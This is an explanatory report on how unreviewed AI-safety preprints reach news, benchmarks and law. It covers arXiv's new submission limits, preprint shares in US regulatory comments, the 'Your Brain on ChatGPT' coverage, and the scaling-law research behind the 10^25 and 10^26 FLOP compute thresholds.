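# How AI safety findings from unreviewed preprints spread into practice and policy

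## What a preprint is, and how its findings reach laboratories and governments

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review, in which independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Most preprints are on free public servers. Physicists began using arXiv in 1991, and it now also carries a large share of new work in mathematics, computer science and AI. The servers bioRxiv and medRxiv cover biology and medicine. In AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, much of the evidence first appears in preprints or in reports that AI companies publish themselves. Journalists, companies and lawmakers often use this evidence before anyone has repeated the work. In this report, "uptake" means any use of such evidence outside research, from a news story to a statute.

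Researchers have several reasons to post papers before review. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as the norm in their field. Interviewees also cited the need to stand out among a huge number of papers, the fear that a rival would publish first, and hiring and promotion. One doctoral student recalled that his field's main conference had recently dropped a rule barring authors from posting or tweeting about a paper in the two months before submission. The sample is too small to show how common these motives are. The same paper cites an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually reach a peer-reviewed venue. That estimate predates the current surge in AI-written papers, and the share may well be lower now.

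### What the servers check

Before a paper appears on arXiv, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the subject checks whether it belongs in the category its author chose, meets ordinary scholarly standards, and contains original research of interest to the field. arXiv can refuse a paper for plagiarism or falsified content. Moderators do not rerun the analysis or send authors comments, and arXiv states that moderation is not peer review. Once a paper is announced, arXiv removes it only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. If its authors later disown it, the paper gets a withdrawal notice, but earlier versions normally stay readable.

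The biology server, bioRxiv, screens submissions slightly differently. According to bioRxiv (2022), staff first confirm that the manuscript is a research article with data, and software checks its text for plagiarism against existing work. A volunteer scientist then considers whether the manuscript is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. The process usually took 24 to 48 hours, and about 5% of submissions failed it. The harm check matters for AI safety because some studies test whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), a statement from openRxiv, which runs both servers, explains that dedicated experts screen research with potential for misuse, including purely computational work, and that the servers sometimes decide such research should wait until after peer review, which leaves the preprint record of the most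 hazardous biology deliberately incomplete.

Neither server establishes that a result is correct.

### arXiv's new limits

arXiv tightened its rules, or its enforcement of them, four times between October 2025 and October 2026. The first change concerned review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog, both kinds of paper in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. arXiv was by then receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and it blamed language models for making papers without new results quick to write. The Decoder noted that these papers had never been an official content type, only something moderators let through at their discretion, and that ordinary research papers were unaffected. Even so, the rule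 bears on AI safety, where a good deal of the debate takes the form of argument rather than experiment.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to be endorsed by an existing author, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough, according to Gault (2026). In May it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. arXiv must have "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, CERN Courier (2026) reported. After the suspension, arXiv asks some of these authors for peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers. Research-integrity specialists welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

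arXiv then introduced a general limit on October 1, 2026, of two new submissions per person per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. By Boboris's figures, monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Avasthi (2026), in an essay against the limit, acknowledged that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. She objects that arXiv has set the monthly supply of science by how much time its volunteers have, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's two.

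The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though that is only one month of data. The limit applies to the person who submits, not to every co-author, so a post on the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would avoid it by taking turns. The total may also be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, and that sound papers could wait days or weeks as a result. If the limit shortens that wait, it will have partly succeeded even if total submissions don't fall.

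A rapid increase in the number of papers also changes how people read. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) describes this with a theoretical model, without data. In the model, ρ is an author's reputation, meaning the probability that a paper by that author is correct. V is the value of using a correct result, D is the damage from using a wrong one, and c is the effort of checking, measured on the same scale. A reader who ignores the paper gets 0. One who trusts it without checking can expect ρV − (1 − ρ)D, and one who checks it, and uses it only if it is correct, can expect ρV − c. Checking is therefore best only when ρ lies between c/V and 1 − c/D. For example, if V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, readers check authors whose reputations lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If c is 0.5 instead, they check only those between 0.5 and 0.75, trust authors above that range and ignore those below it.

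As more papers compete for the same attention, c rises, and once it reaches two thirds in this example, nobody checks anything. This result depends on two optimistic assumptions, that readers know each author's reputation and that a check never fails. Still, it may be a reason to look hardest at findings from famous laboratories, since busy readers are most likely to take those on trust.

### How conferences and journals review

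Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, publish mainly at annual conferences. At NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest, authors submit by a fixed deadline, several reviewers score each paper, and the authors reply. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set a full-paper deadline of May 6 and a decision date of September 24, 141 days later. Authors whose papers are rejected usually revise them and wait for another conference's deadline.

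The volume of submissions is a strain here too. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and describes the difficulty of recruiting enough people to give each paper a fair reading. The 2025 meeting accepted 5,290 papers, just under a quarter, and NeurIPS listed 21,921 technical reviewers. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers and reported an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all submissions, including the 5,042 that authors withdrew. Among papers that reached a decision, 39% were accepted.

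Journals have no common deadline. An editor decides whether a manuscript deserves review, sends it to two or three specialists, and often asks the authors for one or more rounds of revision. This commonly takes six months to a year and a half. Some machine-learning journals accept papers on a rolling schedule, and the NeurIPS (2026) programme included 88 papers that three such journals had already accepted. The time that journal or conference review takes does not show how many errors it catches.

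Company reports often go through neither. The typical one is the system card, a developer's own account of a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, released with the model. A company wants to publish the card on release day, and 141 days later it may already be selling a successor. System cards are also hard to review. One card can cover hacking, biology and deception, more than any one set of reviewers would know, and it may rest on test questions and internal versions of the model that the company keeps private. Company researchers also need a journal's approval less than an academic seeking tenure does. Such reports can still be reviewed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, posted its report on the R1 model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. By then, other groups had spent months building on the preprint.

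### Review, reproducibility and replication

Suppose a team asks a chatbot 200 questions about medicine doses, and two doctors judge 30 of the answers dangerous. The team posts a preprint that reports a 15% rate of dangerous answers.

In peer review, a few specialists would read this (invented) study. They might ask how the team chose the questions or whether the doctors agreed with each other, but they would probably not reread all 200 answers. The result is reproducible if others can obtain it from the original data, code and methods, which here means getting 15% again from the stored answers and the doctors' marks. Replication takes a new study, with new questions or a new model, to test whether dangerous answers appear again.

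A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the doctors misread a unit of measurement, the 15% is perfectly reproducible but wrong. If the company has since updated its chatbot, a replication might find 3% even though the first team was right about the version it tested. Disagreements like the second are common in AI, where the systems under study change every few months. They make it important to state a claim's scope, which is the set of models, tasks, people and conditions to which the evidence applies. A finding holds up when later independent tests support it at the scope its authors first claimed.

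Sever and Teal (2026) write in *Trust Signals and Accountability* that complete methods and verifiable data are arguably more important signs of trustworthiness than the opinions of expert readers. They add that no such sign can establish whether researchers did what they say they did. An independent replication avoids much of that problem because it does not depend on the first team's honesty.

### From a posted paper to a law

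The chatbot study also illustrates how a finding spreads. Its authors announce it in a blog post or on social media the day they post the paper. The announcement has room for the 15% figure and perhaps a chart, but it omits that they deliberately chose difficult doses, which is mentioned only in the methods section. The first caveat is therefore lost before anyone outside the team passes the finding on.

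A reporter on a deadline writes from the announcement and the abstract. The article replaces the exact model version and settings with a brand name or just "AI". It usually omits the sample size too, so readers can't judge the uncertainty. For example, a measured rate of 15% on 200 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 21%. Zhou and colleagues list early press coverage among the recognised drawbacks of preprints, with particular concern for findings that people then put into practice.

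Other researchers cite the paper, often in one clause of an introduction, such as "chatbots give dangerous medical advice." Later authors may copy the clause without reading the original, and after it has been copied a few times it reads like settled knowledge. Corrections spread poorly through these citations. If the team posts a second version that changes the rate from 15% to 9%, the papers that quoted the first version still contain the old figure.

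The finding can pass from the research literature and the press into politics. A witness before a legislative committee has only a few minutes to speak, and an organisation that comments on a draft regulation is usually arguing for something. Both have reason to pick the studies that help their case. They are most likely to omit contrary evidence, such as a second preprint that found hardly any dangerous answers.

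An official scientific assessment, in which a panel of experts summarises the evidence for governments, can restore some of the detail lost as a finding spreads. The International AI Safety Report is the best-known example in this field. Its writers can go back to the original paper, include the sample size and describe the evidence as preliminary. But an assessment has a closing date for new evidence, so the model studied may be a year old when ministers read about it, and a short summary for policymakers leaves out detail again.

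Many AI companies have a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards that a bad result would trigger. A study can supply one of those tests. People may then treat results on the 200 questions as a measure of the danger itself, and it becomes easy to forget that a wrong answer on a screen doesn't necessarily lead to a patient taking the wrong dose.

A law needs a threshold that a court can apply, and a range of 11% to 21% doesn't provide one, so the drafters choose a single number. That number stays in force until someone amends it, long after the company has retired the chatbot. Few findings pass through all these stages in order. A laboratory may act within a week of reading a preprint, and a legislator can cite one directly.

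Judging a finding that spread this way requires knowing exactly what its authors claimed, what their evidence showed, who used it and how soon, and what later tests found. The dates need as much care as the results. If a law cites the dose study six months after posting, and the first replication takes a year, the law relies on one team's 200 questions, even if the replication later confirms the finding.

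## How often policy documents and news reports rely on preprints

The most direct measurement of preprint use in AI policymaking comes from the United States, where a federal agency planning a new rule must usually publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. Of the comments' 4,451 citations to research articles whose review status the team could classify, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints.

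### Comments to US agencies

The team kept only dockets that were clearly about AI and had led to some government response, such as a guidance document. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The team dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed copies from organised letter campaigns. A language model extracted the citations from the rest. The team then checked bibliographic databases to see whether each cited research article had passed peer review by the day the commenter submitted the comment, so a preprint that a journal accepted a month later still counts as a preprint. In a hand check of 180 papers, 169 had the right label. Errors at that rate would change the 41.9% figure by a few percentage points at most.

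The 41.9% figure covers only research citations, which are a minority of the evidence in the comments. More than half of the 26,540 citations went to websites and about a fifth to research articles, so preprints make up roughly 7% of everything cited. The share of unreviewed evidence is higher than 7%, because the website category can include company blog posts and technical reports, most of which no outside specialist has reviewed. The 41.9% calculation also leaves out some of the 5,364 research citations the team found. If all the missing citations were to preprints, the preprint share of research citations would be 52%, and if none were, it would be 35%.

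Many commenters cited the same papers, so the 1,867 citations were to 921 distinct preprints. Of these, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. This share isn't really comparable to the 77% estimate for computer science preprints on arXiv, because many of the cited preprints are recent and may still be under review.

The raw share of preprints ranged from 26.4% of research citations among trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% among civil society organisations. These differences were no longer statistically significant once Tran and colleagues accounted for the length of comments and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Commenters differed more in how they cited their own research:

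| Commenter | Research works cited | Own research | Preprints among own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 748 | 117 | 75 (64.1%) |
| Civil society | 1,302 | 179 | 87 (48.6%) |
| University | 1,146 | 462 | 178 (38.5%) |
| Government | 173 | 27 | 5 (18.5%) |
| Trade association or coalition | 443 | 7 | 2 (28.6%) |

When businesses cited their own research, nearly two thirds of it was unreviewed. That figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Their margin of error, 55% to 72%, is calculated as if the citations were independent, though a few companies may have supplied most of them. Universities cited their own preprints more than twice as many times as businesses did. One likely reason for the high share among businesses is that companies often skip conferences altogether. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation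 Impact* (2025) gives two prominent examples: the technical report on Meta's LLaMA model, which came out only on arXiv, and the one on OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out only on the company's website.

Businesses also included fewer citations of any kind, less than half as many as universities and civil society organisations did in comments of equal length. Whatever influence companies have on AI rules does not seem to come from citing large amounts of research.

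None of this shows that a preprint changed a rule. Tran and colleagues recorded that a commenter cited a paper but did not examine why, so a comment that attacks a preprint's methods counts the same as one that relies on its result. Many of the dockets have produced no regulation, so there is often no outcome to compare with the evidence. Agencies can also mention a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. But they also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments that contained data. Evidence in a comment probably matters sometimes, but nobody has measured how often for AI.

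The paper has smaller problems too. It is a preprint, and although it describes 40 dockets, one of its statistical models lists only 26. The paper also leaves out documents that commenters attached to their letters, including research papers.

### Scholarly papers on AI policy

Tran and colleagues say their figure nearly matches an earlier one, which they describe as a rise in preprint citations in AI policy documents from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. But the earlier count covered scholarly articles, not policy documents. It measured how many articles containing the words "AI" and "policy" in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, cited at least one arXiv preprint. For articles from the United States, the share rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, the European share rose from 4.8% to 38.4%, and South Korea's rose from zero to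 42.2%, though there were only nine South Korean articles in 2015.

The two measurements use different units, so their agreement is a coincidence. An article with 60 references counts fully towards the Web of Science figure if just one is a preprint, whereas Tran and colleagues' method would count one preprint and 59 other references. The search may also have included articles that have nothing to do with government, because in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The rise is so large that it is probably real, but it shows a change in how academics write and can't support a claim about what officials read. The misdescription is a small example of how a finding changes when later authors summarise it in a clause.

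An official who reads only peer-reviewed journals will still meet claims that rest on unreviewed preprints, and these can mislead even a careful reader. Reviewers assess an article's own argument and seldom have time to check the experiments behind each reference. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review of research on the harms of large AI models, searched for work published between January 2018 and July 2023 and found many preprints. Both preprints and peer-reviewed articles had cited some of them extensively.

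### Safety benchmarks

Many of the tests that laboratories run on their models also come from preprints. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a flaw in one affects every result researchers later obtain with it. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and reported that 36% exist only as arXiv preprints.

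That percentage appears to leave out benchmarks with no recorded publication venue. Solanke counts 46 preprints, which is 24% of all 195 benchmarks in the catalogue but 36% of about 128. The share for the whole catalogue could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 67 or so benchmarks without a recorded venue are preprints, to 58%, if all of them are.

Solanke's main example is AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether an attack can make a chatbot comply. The paper that introduced it has more than 2,600 citations but was published only on arXiv, so a great deal of later work relies on an unreviewed paper. Many of the citations are probably to the influential attack method that the paper also presented, rather than to AdvBench.

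It is less clear how much peer review would have helped. Solanke's larger complaint is that benchmarks use the same names for different measurements. A "safety score" can mean how reliably a model withholds forbidden information or a weighted rating of medical safety, and the two aren't comparable. Code repositories are also stale for 137 of the 195 benchmarks, nearly three times the number of known preprints. A conference reviewer sees one benchmark at a time, shortly before publication, and would have difficulty noticing either problem.

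### The International AI Safety Report

An official assessment could in principle filter out weak sources before ministers see them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how its own text is reviewed. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. They considered evidence published before December 2025.

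This description of the process includes no requirement that sources be peer reviewed, and such a requirement would exclude relevant evidence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of the field that included only peer-reviewed research, acknowledges that this restriction left out a significant part of the work on AI safety. An assessment of the newest risks would lose even more, because the newest evidence is the least likely to have been reviewed by a journal.

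The report's reference list marks a source with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. The asterisk indicates a possible conflict of interest but doesn't show whether the work was reviewed. Readers have to check the place of publication in the reference to learn whether a source is a preprint.

The 2026 edition has 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Forty-eight of the first 92 references (52%) name arXiv or bioRxiv as the place of publication. Three more link to arXiv but name a research organisation or no publisher. Of the 48 preprints, 25 have the asterisk, so it does not reliably show whether a paper has been reviewed.

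The 52% is not a reliable estimate for the whole list, because the references are in order of use and the first ones document particular AI models, which developers commonly describe on arXiv. Chapters on jobs or biological weapons may draw on different literature. The count also includes papers that passed review. For example, the report cites the arXiv versions of a 2014 paper on machine translation and a 2020 paper on image recognition, both of which appeared at the ICLR conference years ago. A proper count would require looking up every entry, as Tran and colleagues did for the comments.

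The writers describe the strength of the evidence in the text itself. They cite "early evidence" that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also separate risks supported by robust data, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks supported mostly by laboratory studies, modelling or theory. This is arguably more useful to a minister than a label showing whether each reference was peer reviewed, because a theoretical paper is still theoretical after a journal accepts it.

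### News reports

Research on how journalists label preprints comes largely from the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical preprints became major news. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19*, Fleerackers and colleagues (2022) found that only about half of online stories about preprints from the pandemic's first months indicated that the findings were uncertain, for instance by calling the work preliminary, unreviewed or a preprint. Outlets used these labels inconsistently and more often called the work simply "research".

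It's hard to know how well this applies to AI. Health reporters in 2020 had an obvious reason for caution, since a wrong story could lead readers to take a useless drug. Technology reporters may feel less of that pressure. They also cover company reports, which "preprint" doesn't quite describe and which have no other common label. The pandemic figure may be too favourable for AI coverage, but that is a guess. Even a story that correctly calls a study unreviewed can misstate what the researchers measured, as happened with one of the most widely reported AI preprints of 2025.

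### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, to study 54 participants as they wrote short essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had more trouble remembering what they had written. Kosmyna and her colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt", by analogy with the way programmers create problems for later when they release hasty code.

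Weaker connectivity is not necessarily harmful. A debt accumulates only if the effect lasts after the person stops using the tool. Someone who adds numbers with a calculator presumably does less mental work than someone who adds them on paper, but that difference is little evidence of whether the person can still add a week later.

Kosmyna and colleagues used a fourth session to test whether the effect of using ChatGPT lasts. Only 18 of the 54 participants returned for it, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes in its summary of the study. Nine of the 18 had used ChatGPT in the first three sessions and now wrote without it. They remained less engaged than people who had worked unaided all along. The comparison was unfair because those people had already practised writing unaided three times in the experiment, while the nine were doing it for the first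 time. Lack of practice could explain some or all of the gap, and the evidence for a lasting effect consists only of this comparison.

The headlines were much broader. *TIME* reported that ChatGPT may be eroding critical thinking skills, although the experiment did not test critical thinking as a skill, and posts on social media went further. On the project's website, the researchers asked people, especially journalists, not to use words such as "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", because the paper had not used them. The request was sensible but addressed only part of the problem, because the paper's own subtitle includes the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt", which is the claim with the least evidence behind it.

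Specialists took longer to respond. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) posted *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also a preprint, in January, about seven months after the original. They congratulated the team on starting a lively debate but argued for a more conservative reading of the results, citing concerns including the small sample, the analysis of the EEG signals, and inconsistencies in how the paper reports its findings. The comment contains no new experiment, so it gives reasons to doubt the finding without showing that the finding is wrong.

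The study has also affected how people design software. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that questions students about their essays and refuses to write or rewrite any text. It bases this central design decision partly on the MIT study, which it calls the "first neuroimaging evidence" of cognitive debt. It also says the effect persisted when participants were told to treat ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", although none of the study's three groups was defined by such an instruction. The tool may well be a good idea, because teachers had reasons to want students to write their own essays long before the study, but the preprint adds less to those reasons than *Prober.ai* suggests.

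The term "cognitive debt" has spread further than the EEG study's result. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a later use in software engineering, where the term means that a team gradually loses its shared understanding of the system it maintains. The EEG study observed 54 people writing essays alone, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about teams of programmers. A reader who meets the term in both places could easily take the study as evidence for that claim.

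Some later authors have been more careful to say whether a study has been peer reviewed. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, gives the sample size and the word "preprint" beside its summary of the MIT study. But it mentions "lingering effects" without saying how few people took part in the last session. *PAUSE* appeared in September 2026, fifteen months after Kosmyna and colleagues posted the MIT study, and still listed it as unreviewed.

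## Scaling laws and the computing thresholds written into law

Several laws now single out AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The reasoning is that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, which makes it more capable, so it could do more harm. Researchers have tested the link between compute and prediction many times, mostly in preprints, but they have much less evidence that models trained with more compute are more dangerous.

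### How compute predicts loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute increased. If a developer divides compute C well between model size and data, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so using ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11%. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude in compute.

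The same paper gives the usual way to estimate C. To process one token, a model with N parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the curves were so regular, and they left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They also expected their equations to fail at or before 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because two of them contradict each other there. Even the top of that range is below the thresholds that the EU and California later adopted.

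### Dividing compute between model size and data

By Kaplan's equations, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded from more than 400 trained models that earlier large language models had been trained on too little data for their size. They found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2-fold each for ten times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and more than four times its data, using about the same compute. Chinchilla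 scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and beat it on a wide range of other tasks.

The disagreement between the two teams went unexplained for two more years. Kaplan's unadjusted results had the best model size growing as C^0.88, and Hoffmann's had it growing as C^0.5. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first repeated Kaplan's approach on two datasets and got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86. They then removed the differences one at a time. Counting the work done in the model's last layer brought the exponent down to about 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an early phase in which the size of each adjustment to the model gradually increases, brought it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to about 0.50, matching Hoffmann's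 law. Hoffmann's team had attributed the disagreement to the way Kaplan's team reduced the size of adjustments later in training, but correcting that made little difference.

Hoffmann's paper also contained an error. The team had estimated the law in three ways, and the error was in the third, which fitted a formula to the losses of all their models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered about 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The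 paper had passed peer review at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 with the mistake in it.

The correction strengthened the main finding of Hoffmann's paper. The faulty formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one gives about 20, which matches Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues subtitled their paper "A replication attempt", but because they trained no new models, it was a check of reproducibility. Porian and colleagues did train new models, so their work is stronger evidence for Hoffmann's result.

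The corrected formula makes Gopher's problem easy to see:

Loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The first number is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. The second and third terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. For Gopher, the formula gives about 0.05 for parameters and 0.13 for data, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. For Chinchilla, both terms are about 0.08, and the total loss is lower.

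None of these corrections changes how a compute threshold works, because the laws count total compute however the developer divides it between model size and training data. One weakness of such rules is that they would treat Gopher and Chinchilla alike because the two models used nearly the same compute, even though Chinchilla was clearly more capable.

### How 10^26 entered policy

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed registration, reporting and safety standards for the most capable models. The preprint lists 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A regulator would have to identify such models before anyone had found the dangerous abilities, so the preprint suggested, as a first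 approach, looking at models trained with very large amounts of compute. An appendix gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and used scaling laws to argue that greater compute is associated with broader ability.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation. They also wanted its scope to depend on more than compute, since good data and better algorithms can produce a leading model too.

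President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023 and used the same number, 10^26 operations. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies above the threshold had to notify the government before developing a model, report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. The order cites no research for the number, so only its timing and the shared figure connect it to the preprint. A link is plausible, but the drafters may have got the number from another source. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who recommended 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

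The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then evaluate the model and assess and reduce its risks. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. A recital describes training compute as a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities but doesn't name a study. Here too, only timing links the threshold to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the EU's number is a tenth of the preprint's.

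California documented its reasoning better. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), names three inspirations for the bill: an earlier California bill, SB 1047; the EU AI Act; and a report from a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. It explains the choice of compute by stating that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", with a footnote citing the experts' report rather than Kaplan or Hoffmann.

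That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in turn cites the thresholds in Biden's order and the EU Act as notable examples. It warns that thresholds are imperfect, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold splits models into two groups. California's drafters therefore relied mainly on earlier legislation and an expert review, and the scaling-law preprints influenced them at most indirectly.

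The committee's analysis misstates SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, which is a speed. The actual threshold is a total of 10^26 operations. The text of SB 53 uses the correct unit.

Some research now uses the legal thresholds. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses the EU and Californian thresholds to define frontier models. It adds a second test based on dangerous abilities, so that its proposal would also cover small but dangerous models. A reader who sees only the numbers could easily assume that researchers had found them by experiment.

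### Where real models fall

Meta's Llama 3.1, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's training run used nearly four times the EU threshold of computation and well under half of California's. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on more than 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

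The same calculation gives widely varying results for other models. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so N is 37 billion.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | No | No |
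| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The California committee's analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but R1 falls far below the compute threshold in the bill's own definition. The main training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, used about a thirtieth of that compute, and the further training that turned V3 into R1 was far too small to close the gap.

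### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against these rules in a 2024 preprint, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She had been one of the 24 authors listed on *Frontier AI Regulation*, though being listed did not imply full agreement with it. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data and training methods can make a small model outperform a much larger one. She therefore expected the thresholds to miss dangerous models.

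Newsom raised a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but attaches very different duties to it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

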